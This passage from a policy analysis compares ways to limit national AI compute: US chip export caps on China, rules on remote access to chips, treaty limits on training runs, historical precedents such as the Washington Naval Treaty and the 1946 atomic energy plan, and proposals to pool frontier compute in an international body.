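Suppose the United States starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and China with 1 million. American customers then buy 4 million H200s, which allows Chinese customers to buy 2 million, the most that Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could permit:

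10 million ÷ 1 million = 10 to 1; later, 14 million ÷ 3 million = 4.7 to 1

China's share of the two countries' combined stock has risen from 9% to 18%, even though no seller has broken the limit. If both countries kept buying only H200s on these terms, the ratio between their stocks would continue to fall towards 2 to 1.

In practice, American companies are also buying newer chips that China cannot get. If they added 10 million H100-equivalents of these, the United States would have 24 million to China's 3 million, or 8 to 1. China would still have gained ground, but much less. The outcome depends on how fast American companies buy newer chips and whether the US government later lets China buy them too. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that the gap would narrow further if the government applied the same 50% limit to more powerful chips.

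### Setting the ratio directly

In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of the American total, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. The United States would stop approving chip exports when its lead fell below 10 to 1 and could resume when the lead recovered. The plan would also limit the quality of exported chips to slightly better than those China could make in large numbers.

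A limit on chip quality alone would let China make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Huawei already makes up for its own weaker chips by using more of them. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) acknowledges that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server system outperforms a comparable Nvidia system, but only by using more than five times as many chips. The committee calls aggregate compute the most decisive factor in advanced AI.

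Moolenaar's April 2026 discussion draft, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (SCALE Act), is much stricter than the 10 to 1 proposal. The Commerce Department would by default refuse any sale that raised the compute of China, Russia, Iran and other listed adversaries above 5% of the American total, a ratio of 20 to 1. The draft counts chips the adversaries make, chips they import, and chips they own or rent abroad.

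On current estimates, the adversaries are already far over that limit. If about three quarters of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in the United States at the end of 2025, the limit of 5% of the American stock would have been about 750,000. ChinaTalk estimated that China alone could use 2.8 million. The American stock would have to reach 56 million before that amount fell within the limit, so in practice the draft would at first be close to a ban.

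The SCALE Act's quality limit would let China buy chips up to 110% as powerful as its own best chip, provided that Chinese factories made enough of that chip to meet at least a quarter of the listed adversaries' demand. If no Chinese chip met that test, the department would refuse all sales. The draft would thus allow exports only where they might take customers from an established Chinese product, which fits its stated aim of keeping adversaries reliant on American hardware.

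Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current one. They take the administration's wish to export as given and look for a ratio that would permit substantial sales without greatly improving China's position. In the earlier example, where the American stock grows to 24 million, China could have 2.4 million at a 10 to 1 ratio and 3 million at 8 to 1. If China started with 1 million and made another 500,000 itself, the United States could sell it 900,000 at 10 to 1 and 1.5 million at 8 to 1.

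The main practical difficulty is estimating China's existing stock and its own production, which are both subtracted to get the permitted sales. Estimates of Chinese production vary widely, and an error of 500,000 in either figure would change the permitted sales by the same amount. Moolenaar suggested that American intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that one mistaken estimate would distort a year of licensing. They would choose a higher ratio if the greater danger is letting too many chips through, and a lower one if the greater danger is losing harmless sales.

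### The November 2026 rule

A limit on chip sales does little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. American law allowed this for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), traces the gap to an official 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

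The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, drew attention to the problem. The company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed struck $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

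The rule that formally ended the diffusion rule also narrowed this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. The owner or operator also needs a licence if a data centre starts providing this much compute to such companies after the chips have arrived. Owners and operators of data centres that already did so have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence.

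The threshold is tiny next to the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad, so the rule could affect most of that capacity. A Chinese company might still get around the rule by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a large model but workable for running one. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, such as those that shops and social media companies use, so someone has to check that chips rented for this purpose are not used for anything else. The bureau aimed the rule at data centres overseas, so the rule does not appear to stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

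The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. As under the diffusion rule, an American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. But the new rule sets no national allocations, so the bureau can approve any number of chips for these countries or refuse them all.

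The rule also gives chip designers in countries subject to licensing fewer ways to show that the chips they order from contract manufacturers fall outside the controls. Without such a check, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have them made in the same factories in Taiwan.

### The case for acting alone

A supply cap has the advantage of not needing the agreement of the country it restricts. China would have to sign a treaty that held it to a tenth of American compute, but the United States can impose the same limit on its own exports through a regulation. It can also do so quickly. Both of the bureau's 2026 rules took effect on publication, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual public comment period.

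A supplier also acts before the buyer has the chips, and refusing an export licence is simpler than making another country give up hardware it already owns. India's payments operator similarly found it much easier to limit WhatsApp's growth than to reduce the market shares of PhonePe and Google Pay. But a supplier cannot undo a mistaken approval, and chips last for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before tighter controls in 2023.

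Control over supply also gives the United States bargaining power. Winter-Levy describes how G42, an Emirati technology company whose investors include a state fund, sought access to Nvidia chips. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. American officials obtained changes in security and ownership that they could hardly have demanded from a foreign company that did not need American chips.

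### The supplier's own share

Supply caps do not limit how much compute the supplier can hold. Under Moolenaar's 10 to 1 proposal, the United States would have at least 91% of the two countries' combined compute, and could have 99%. The diffusion rule likewise set a minimum for American companies' compute at home, but no maximum. Winter-Levy expected the rule to encourage more data-centre construction in the United States.

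Supporters reply that the most capable AI systems are safer concentrated in the United States and a few close allies than spread among governments that might misuse them or pass them to China. This answers critics who mainly fear Chinese power, but not those who fear that a single government, including the American one, could dominate through AI. For them, a supply cap makes the problem worse by removing possible counterweights.

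The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory try to limit American compute, since Nvidia's chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Either government could make deliveries conditional on the United States accepting a ceiling, but neither appears to have tried. Both rely heavily on American military support, and the Netherlands could not cut off the machines without also hurting chipmakers in other friendly countries.

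### Other suppliers and smuggled chips

Nvidia and Oracle fought the diffusion rule hard, and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies had sales at stake, but they also argued on strategic grounds that rationing chips to most of the world would push middle-tier countries to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and that American companies would lose those markets for good.

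The Biden administration answered that China had few chips to spare. Winter-Levy noted in January 2025 that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, while Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling foreign ones. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so it could not supply both China and a large export market. This argument would weaken if Chinese chip production grew, and restrictions give China a reason to expand production.

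The administration's case for selling H200s rests partly on the same concern, since Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But a generous export limit cannot keep China dependent if its government would rather build up domestic suppliers. In December 2025, shortly after President Trump announced that he would allow the sales, White House AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

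Smuggling is a more immediate weakness. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, 13 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country. But leaky controls can still restrict supply. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times the estimated number of smuggled chips, so smuggling evidently fell well short of demand.

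Better checks on location could reduce the leakage. The diffusion rule required national companies seeking approval to explain how they would prove that their chips had stayed in the permitted country. One method it suggested was to measure how quickly a chip responded to a nearby secure server. No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. This check could reveal that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China, but not whether a Chinese customer was remotely using a chip still in Malaysia. Data centre licensing has to cover remote use separately.

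### Rules that change with the administration

A government that controls the supply of chips can impose or drop a cap without anyone's consent. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after the Biden administration issued it. It then relaxed the controls on H200 sales to China in January 2026 and tightened those on remote access in November. A data centre can take years to plan and build, so a country or company that plans its investments around one set of limits may face different ones by the time it finishes building.

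Frequent changes also weaken the supplier's bargaining power. In early 2025, middle-tier governments could double their chip allocations by making security commitments. By mid-May, governments that had made no commitments were no worse off for it. The next time an administration offers similar terms, some governments may wait for its successor.

Some flexibility is useful because a limit set as a fixed number of chips soon goes out of date, and one set as a ratio depends on estimates that need correcting. The SCALE Act would write the 5% limit into law but let the Commerce Department revise how it measures compute after two years. The department would have to give Congress 90 days' notice of any change, and either of two committees could block it. Courts might not uphold the committee veto, since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions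 by a vote of only one chamber.

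## Limiting every country by treaty

A treaty could limit the AI compute of every country that signed it, including the country with the most. Such a country cap would limit the United States as well as China, whereas American supply caps limit only other countries.

### The case for a mutual limit

Governments with little compute have the clearest reason to want a mutual limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself and threatens war. The two governments agree to slow American development, and most of the monitoring falls on the United States because most of the chips are there. In return, China might also receive older American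 models or a share of the economic gains.

The leading country would give up an advantage, so it would want its rivals to stop too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

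A country cap also treats public and private compute alike. The national total would stay the same if a government moved 100,000 chips from a cloud company to a military laboratory, or if a court split Google into three companies. Other governments would not have to work out which firms answer to the state. But each government could divide its allowance as it liked, so one company or ministry could still hold most of it.

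### What the proposals limit

A compute treaty could limit three different things:

- **The size of a training run.** No developer may use more than a set number of operations to train a model.
- **The total stock of chips.** Governments limit how many AI chips exist, usually by limiting how many factories may make each year.
- **Each country's share.** Each country may hold no more than a set fraction of the total.

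The most detailed drafts rely on the first kind of limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, as would an earlier draft treaty from 2023. The ban would be the same for every country, but it would not change their unequal stocks of chips. If every chip ran at half its peak 8-bit speed, the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States could perform 10^24 operations in just over a minute, and China's chips would need about nine minutes. Under the ban, neither country could use that capacity for one large training run, but the United States could still run about eight times as many copies of an existing model as China.

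*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two kinds. Its proposal would limit training runs, partly through hardware that stops working at a set number of operations, and would add production caps and quotas for chips. A production quota would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips, but it would limit a particular country only if governments also agreed who could buy them.

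No treaty proposal appears to assign each country a share of the world's compute. The ratios now under discussion, such as 10 to 1 and 20 to 1, come from American export policy, in which the United States chooses the numbers for both sides.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published their draft in November 2025. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely, and that a halt might have to last for decades.

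The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. At first they would be its only members, and it could act only when both agreed, so they would have equal votes despite their very unequal stocks of compute. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that coordinated inspections. Other countries could join the agreement, but the council could amend it without their consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections.

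The draft sorts training runs by size:

- **Above 10^24 operations.** Parties would ban these runs. For further training of models that already existed, the limit would be 10^23.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24.** American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22.** Developers would need no approval.

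The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train V3, and OpenAI used about 20 times the limit to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Companies could keep running those models but could not train larger successors.

A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years, a run of about 10^23 operations could achieve what once took 10^24. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They admit that such bans are controversial. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research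 ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Finding the chips and tracking new ones

To enforce the training limits, each party would have to locate every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a declared facility open to inspection within 120 days. Parties would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

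Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips because a training run on a cluster that size could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The earlier version set it at eight. Lower thresholds cover more secret projects but are harder to enforce, since a room with 50 chips is harder to find than a data centre with 100,000.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, because a country could use the equipment to make chips for years after leaving the agreement. Parties would by default refuse to sell chips or equipment to outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that, among the methods these checks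 depend on, the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

The council could choose to cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, which is the closest measure to a limit on the stock of chips. The cap would allow enough production to replace old chips and expand the stock modestly. If each country only replaced the chips it had, the United States would roughly keep its lead.

That lead would matter less while large training runs were banned and existing models could do little AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. If models became able to do much of the research themselves, the number of chips in each country would matter a great deal, and an agreement would also have to control how companies ran their models.

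A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under it.

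### Two other designs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in 2023. It has the same upper limit of 10^24 operations and requires safeguards for models above 10^21. It is stricter than the MIRI draft on existing models because it bans possessing or using any model above the upper limit, which would have made GPT-4 illegal.

The 2023 draft is much looser in other respects. Any two countries could bring it into force by ratifying it, even if neither had many chips. Countries would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate an inspection agency later. They would review the limits at least once a year and refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A country could leave after six months' notice and keep its chips.

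Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would let development continue under supervision:

- **Domestic regulation.** Governments would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, and might later require permission.
- **An International AI Agency.** Modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set common standards and check that national regulators applied them.
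- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
- **A joint project.** The United States and its allies would train frontier models together, a form of pooling.

The third institution makes the others enforceable. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain runs through only a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group could make the agreement work. Countries cannot get around it for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

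The agreement would not limit compliant countries' share of compute, because they could buy as many chips as they liked. The United States could expand its compute without limit as long as its regulation passed inspection. For countries outside the agreement, the effect would be like a supply cap imposed jointly by several suppliers. Belfield expects that China would probably not join the agency at first, but argues that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips.

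Belfield also accepts that critics could object to the agreement as they do to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large buyers of chips, might resent having to meet standards that the chipmaking countries wrote.

### How a treaty could divide compute

A treaty that set shares of compute would need a rule for allocating them. The table applies four possible rules to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. About 15 million of these are in the United States. China has about 1.8 million, counting the chips its companies own and an estimate of smuggled chips.

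| Rule | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze present ratios | 15 million | 1.8 million | 3.2 million |
| Parity between the leaders, at 40% each | 8 million | 8 million | 4 million |
| Equal amounts per person | 0.8 million | 3.4 million | 15.8 million |
| No country above 50% | Up to 10 million | Up to 10 million | Up to 10 million each |

**Freezing present ratios** would benefit the United States most. It would also be the easiest rule to introduce, because no country would have to give up any chips. But if the world's stock of AI compute doubled, the gap between the United States and China would grow from 13.2 million H100-equivalents to 26.4 million, and countries that have barely started building would stay far behind.

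The negotiators would also have to agree on the present ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan's range for the American lead over China, 9:1 to 12:1, would put China's limit between 1.25 million and 1.67 million. Governments that knew a freeze was coming would also have a strong reason to build as much as possible before it took effect.

**Parity between the leaders** would in principle benefit China, which would need more than 6 million additional H100-equivalents to reach its limit. Parity would limit American compute immediately, but Huawei's output is so small that most of China's allowance would go unused for years unless the United States relaxed its export controls. Whether the United States would accept parity is also disputed.

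**Equal amounts per person** would favour populous countries with few chips. India, with about 18% of the world's people, could hold 3.6 million H100-equivalents, 72 times its basic allocation under the American diffusion rule. The United States would have to give up about 94% of its stock, so it would almost certainly refuse. If the treaty let countries lease out unused allowances, as some climate agreements let countries trade emissions, the United States could keep much of its compute by paying India and others. A treaty could instead divide compute by need, but every government would then have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

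A 50% ceiling on any one country's share of AI compute would currently affect only the United States. To get down to 50%, it would have to retire 10 million of its 15 million chips, or stop adding chips until the rest of the world's stock grew from 5 million to 15 million. That growth would take about 19 months if the stock doubled every year.

American companies could also comply by moving 5 million H100-equivalents to Canada or Malaysia, where they would count towards that country's total. But the American government would still have considerable power over the chips' owners. A treaty could prevent this by counting chips towards both the country where they are and the country where their owner is based. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so the United States would then exceed a 50% ceiling wherever those companies put their data centres.

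Any of these rules would also have to define a country. The European Union could count as one holder or 27, and close allies that shared their data centres might have an advantage over a country that had to rely on its own.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have divided a strategic technology by ratio before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

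The treaty set a maximum tonnage for each navy's capital ships, meaning its battleships and battlecruisers, and a separate one for aircraft carriers:

| Party | Capital ships, tons | Share of capital-ship total | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 |
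| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 |

These limits combined two of the allocation rules. The United States and Britain had parity, and the ratio between the United States and Japan roughly reflected their existing fleets. The American delegation counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which raised its own total. A freeze on compute would raise the similar question of how to count data centres under construction. The treaty also counted the whole British Empire, including Canada, Australia and India, as one holder.

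The limits were fixed amounts, so they capped the size of the fleets as well as the ratio between them. No navy could justify building more by saying that the others had grown. Fixed limits suited ships that served for 20 years better than they would suit AI chips.

### Why Japan accepted a smaller share

Japan's negotiators wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. The Americans held out partly because their codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept the lower figure. In return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the United States and Britain pledged not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases from which they could challenge Japan. With 60% of the tonnage and no large American base nearby, Japan was secure in its own waters. A country that accepted a small share of compute might want a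 similar concession, such as access to foreign models.

Japan and Britain would also have been worse off without a treaty. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes how both governments expected to lose a building race against the richer United States. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese navy, said that Japan was "simply not up to it". Britain's economy had shrunk by almost 10% in 1921, and its newspapers were attacking the cost of warships. The US Congress also wanted to spend less on the navy.

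AI puts much less pressure on government budgets than battleships did, because private companies pay for most data centres and expect to profit from them. Scher lists private ownership among the main differences between AI and earlier arms control. An American president who signed a compute treaty would save the Treasury little and have to restrain some of the country's most valuable companies.

### What the naval treaty restrained

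Under the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships, and all five countries agreed to pause construction for ten years, with a few exceptions. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

The competition moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not cap. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. The main navies soon began building cruisers up to those limits, and some Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded them. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on a cap at Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, they agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

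The treaty also let navies turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and in 1941 both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were battleships, which the treaty had limited. A compute treaty could fail in a similar way if it capped only the chips that mattered most when governments signed it. Chipmakers might design products just outside the definition, as Nvidia did with the H20, or a new kind of chip might become more important than the capped ones.

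### Japan's exit

Many Japanese officers resented the 60% ratio from the start, and their faction gained influence in the early 1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

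*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that once Japan stopped recognising the naval limits, it could build freely, while the other countries had spent years planning their navies around them. It warns that if the United States accepted limits on AI, China could likewise honour them until it was ready to leave.

Japan's notice freed its rivals at the same time as Japan, because under the treaty's terms one country's notice ended it for everyone. The United States, Britain and France agreed to new limits on the size of ships in 1936, but with an escape clause that they used two years later. Maurer and Maurer blame the slow American response more on domestic politics than on the treaty. Isolationism was strong during the Depression, and President Roosevelt kept hoping that restraint would bring Japan back to the negotiating table. Japan could not keep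 up once the United States started building in earnest.

R Street also objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. This is a good argument against limiting models by size, but a share treaty would count chips. H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit, but so was tonnage, which didn't measure a ship's speed or the quality of its guns. The negotiators in 1922 made tonnage workable by agreeing to define it as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

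A sudden exit from an AI treaty would be more dangerous than one from a naval treaty because developers can train models much faster than shipyards can build battleships. Japan gave its rivals two years' notice, and the *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after that notice. A country that left a compute treaty with its data centres intact could start a large training run the same day and finish it within months. The MIRI draft would prevent this by requiring a departing country to give up its large clusters first, but a government determined to leave would have a strong reason to ignore that requirement.

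## Pooling frontier compute in an international body

Governments would struggle to agree on any formula for dividing compute by treaty. Pooling avoids that negotiation by placing the frontier data centres under a body that governments control together. Members share the body's decisions and models instead of dividing up its chips. No member then has to fear that a rival's share of the largest clusters is growing, because those clusters belong to all of them.

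Joint control could also slow the race to release models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies that stop for safety tests fall behind competitors, whereas a single project could decide how to balance building more capable systems with studying their risks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives this argument great weight. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, and more cheaply. Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI was rapidly improving itself, and that a project without close rivals could pause that long without being overtaken.

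Pooling also lets countries split the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people later use it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Belfield estimates that a cluster typically costs around ten times as much as a single frontier training run on it.

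Members of a pool still have to agree on how to divide votes, where to put the data centres and who may use the finished models. They could also run the pool's models on any compute they keep outside the pool.

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The US government proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only government with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led work on the plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. They recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the authority would have had a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy. It would have owned the dangerous plants and materials and relied less on inspecting other owners.

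The reasoning in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* carries over to chips quite well. Only a few places had rich deposits of uranium, and the report warns that the danger of atomic war would remain very great as long as nations or their citizens competed in the field. The international authority it proposed would also have to do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

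The plan also allowed for the possibility that a government would seize the plants on its own soil. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no host could gain a decisive advantage by turning aggressive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described a seizure under this arrangement as "a clear signal of warlike intent", and other countries could then respond alone or together.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (*The Manhattan Project*). Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed its own plan, to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange controls later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies both plans for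 lessons about later technologies.

Neither side would accept the other's order of steps. The United States meant to keep its atomic monopoly while the authority took shape, as *This Day In History* notes, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign control of its atomic industry while the United States still had bombs. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A compute pool would face the same difficulty if the United States kept a large stock of chips of its own while asking China to stop building.

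### Four designs and a looser variant

Recent proposals differ mainly in how much of the world's frontier AI development the pool would take over.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving an international consortium a complete monopoly on advanced AI training. Only the consortium could train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 operations. It would work at one highly secure site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member governments would require cloud companies to block larger training runs elsewhere. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build more capable ones only if it succeeded.

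Any country could join MAGIC, and the United States and China might lead it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the scientific results to attract poorer countries, which would otherwise have little influence over AI. Only MAGIC could train advanced models, but they propose no voting rule and leave open who would decide what it builds. They also set political feasibility aside.

Forethought's plan starts with a smaller group of countries and bases its structure on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The plan's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join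 later by buying equity.

Under the Intelsat plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would receive some equity, access to its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

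An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), proposed in 2026, would take over more hardware than MAGIC or the Intelsat plan. It would gather most frontier compute, for both training and running models, at a few closely monitored sites. Its early structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to put industries essential to war under joint management. A strong executive could act quickly, but governments would keep a check on its main decisions and a parliament could dismiss it.

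The IOCCR would punish violations by withdrawing access to its best models, and in serious cases by cutting a country's general computing power. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members. States would also keep their own means of stopping the organisation, including remote shut-off switches and, as a last resort, military strikes. Once the situation was stable, governments would get back some compute under quotas that took account of population and need. Members would then face the problem of dividing compute again, but would have an institution to manage it.

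Abecassis and colleagues instead propose a joint project for "bridge powers," countries with substantial AI talent and some compute, but too little to keep up with the United States and China on their own. Under their blueprint, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, these countries would train frontier models at a few shared facilities and divide the costs and licensing rights. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight. The project would not claim a monopoly, so American and Chinese companies could carry on as before.

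The partnership proposed in the Oxford blueprint would start with far less compute than the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues count about 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters in the six G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. By this count, which covers only part of the world's stock, the six together had about a fourteenth of the American total. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expected by 2027, but in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun. The partnership would also depend on American chips, so a US supply cap could stop it from growing.

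The same Carnegie Endowment researchers propose a looser coalition that includes the United States. Democracies would speed up one another's data-centre investments, cooperate on safety research and perhaps give members preferential access to chips. The coalition would have no formal body or votes, and existing owners would keep their compute, so this is coordination rather than pooling in the strict sense. Members would gain influence by hosting data centres, since even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take it offline.

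| Design | Members | Votes | Location of chips | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | No rule proposed | One site in a neutral country | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Intelsat plan | Nine founders; others buy in | By equity, with 52% for the US | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Benefits if they comply, no AI-related trade if they don't |
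| IOCCR | Open to all, ideally including the US and China | More support needed for heavier penalties | A few remote, monitored sites | Pressure to join, including threats of intervention |
| Oxford blueprint | Countries other than the US and China | No fixed shares | A few core facilities in member countries | Free to train their own models |
| Carnegie coalition | The US and other democracies | None | Spread among members, under existing owners | Possibly less access to chips |

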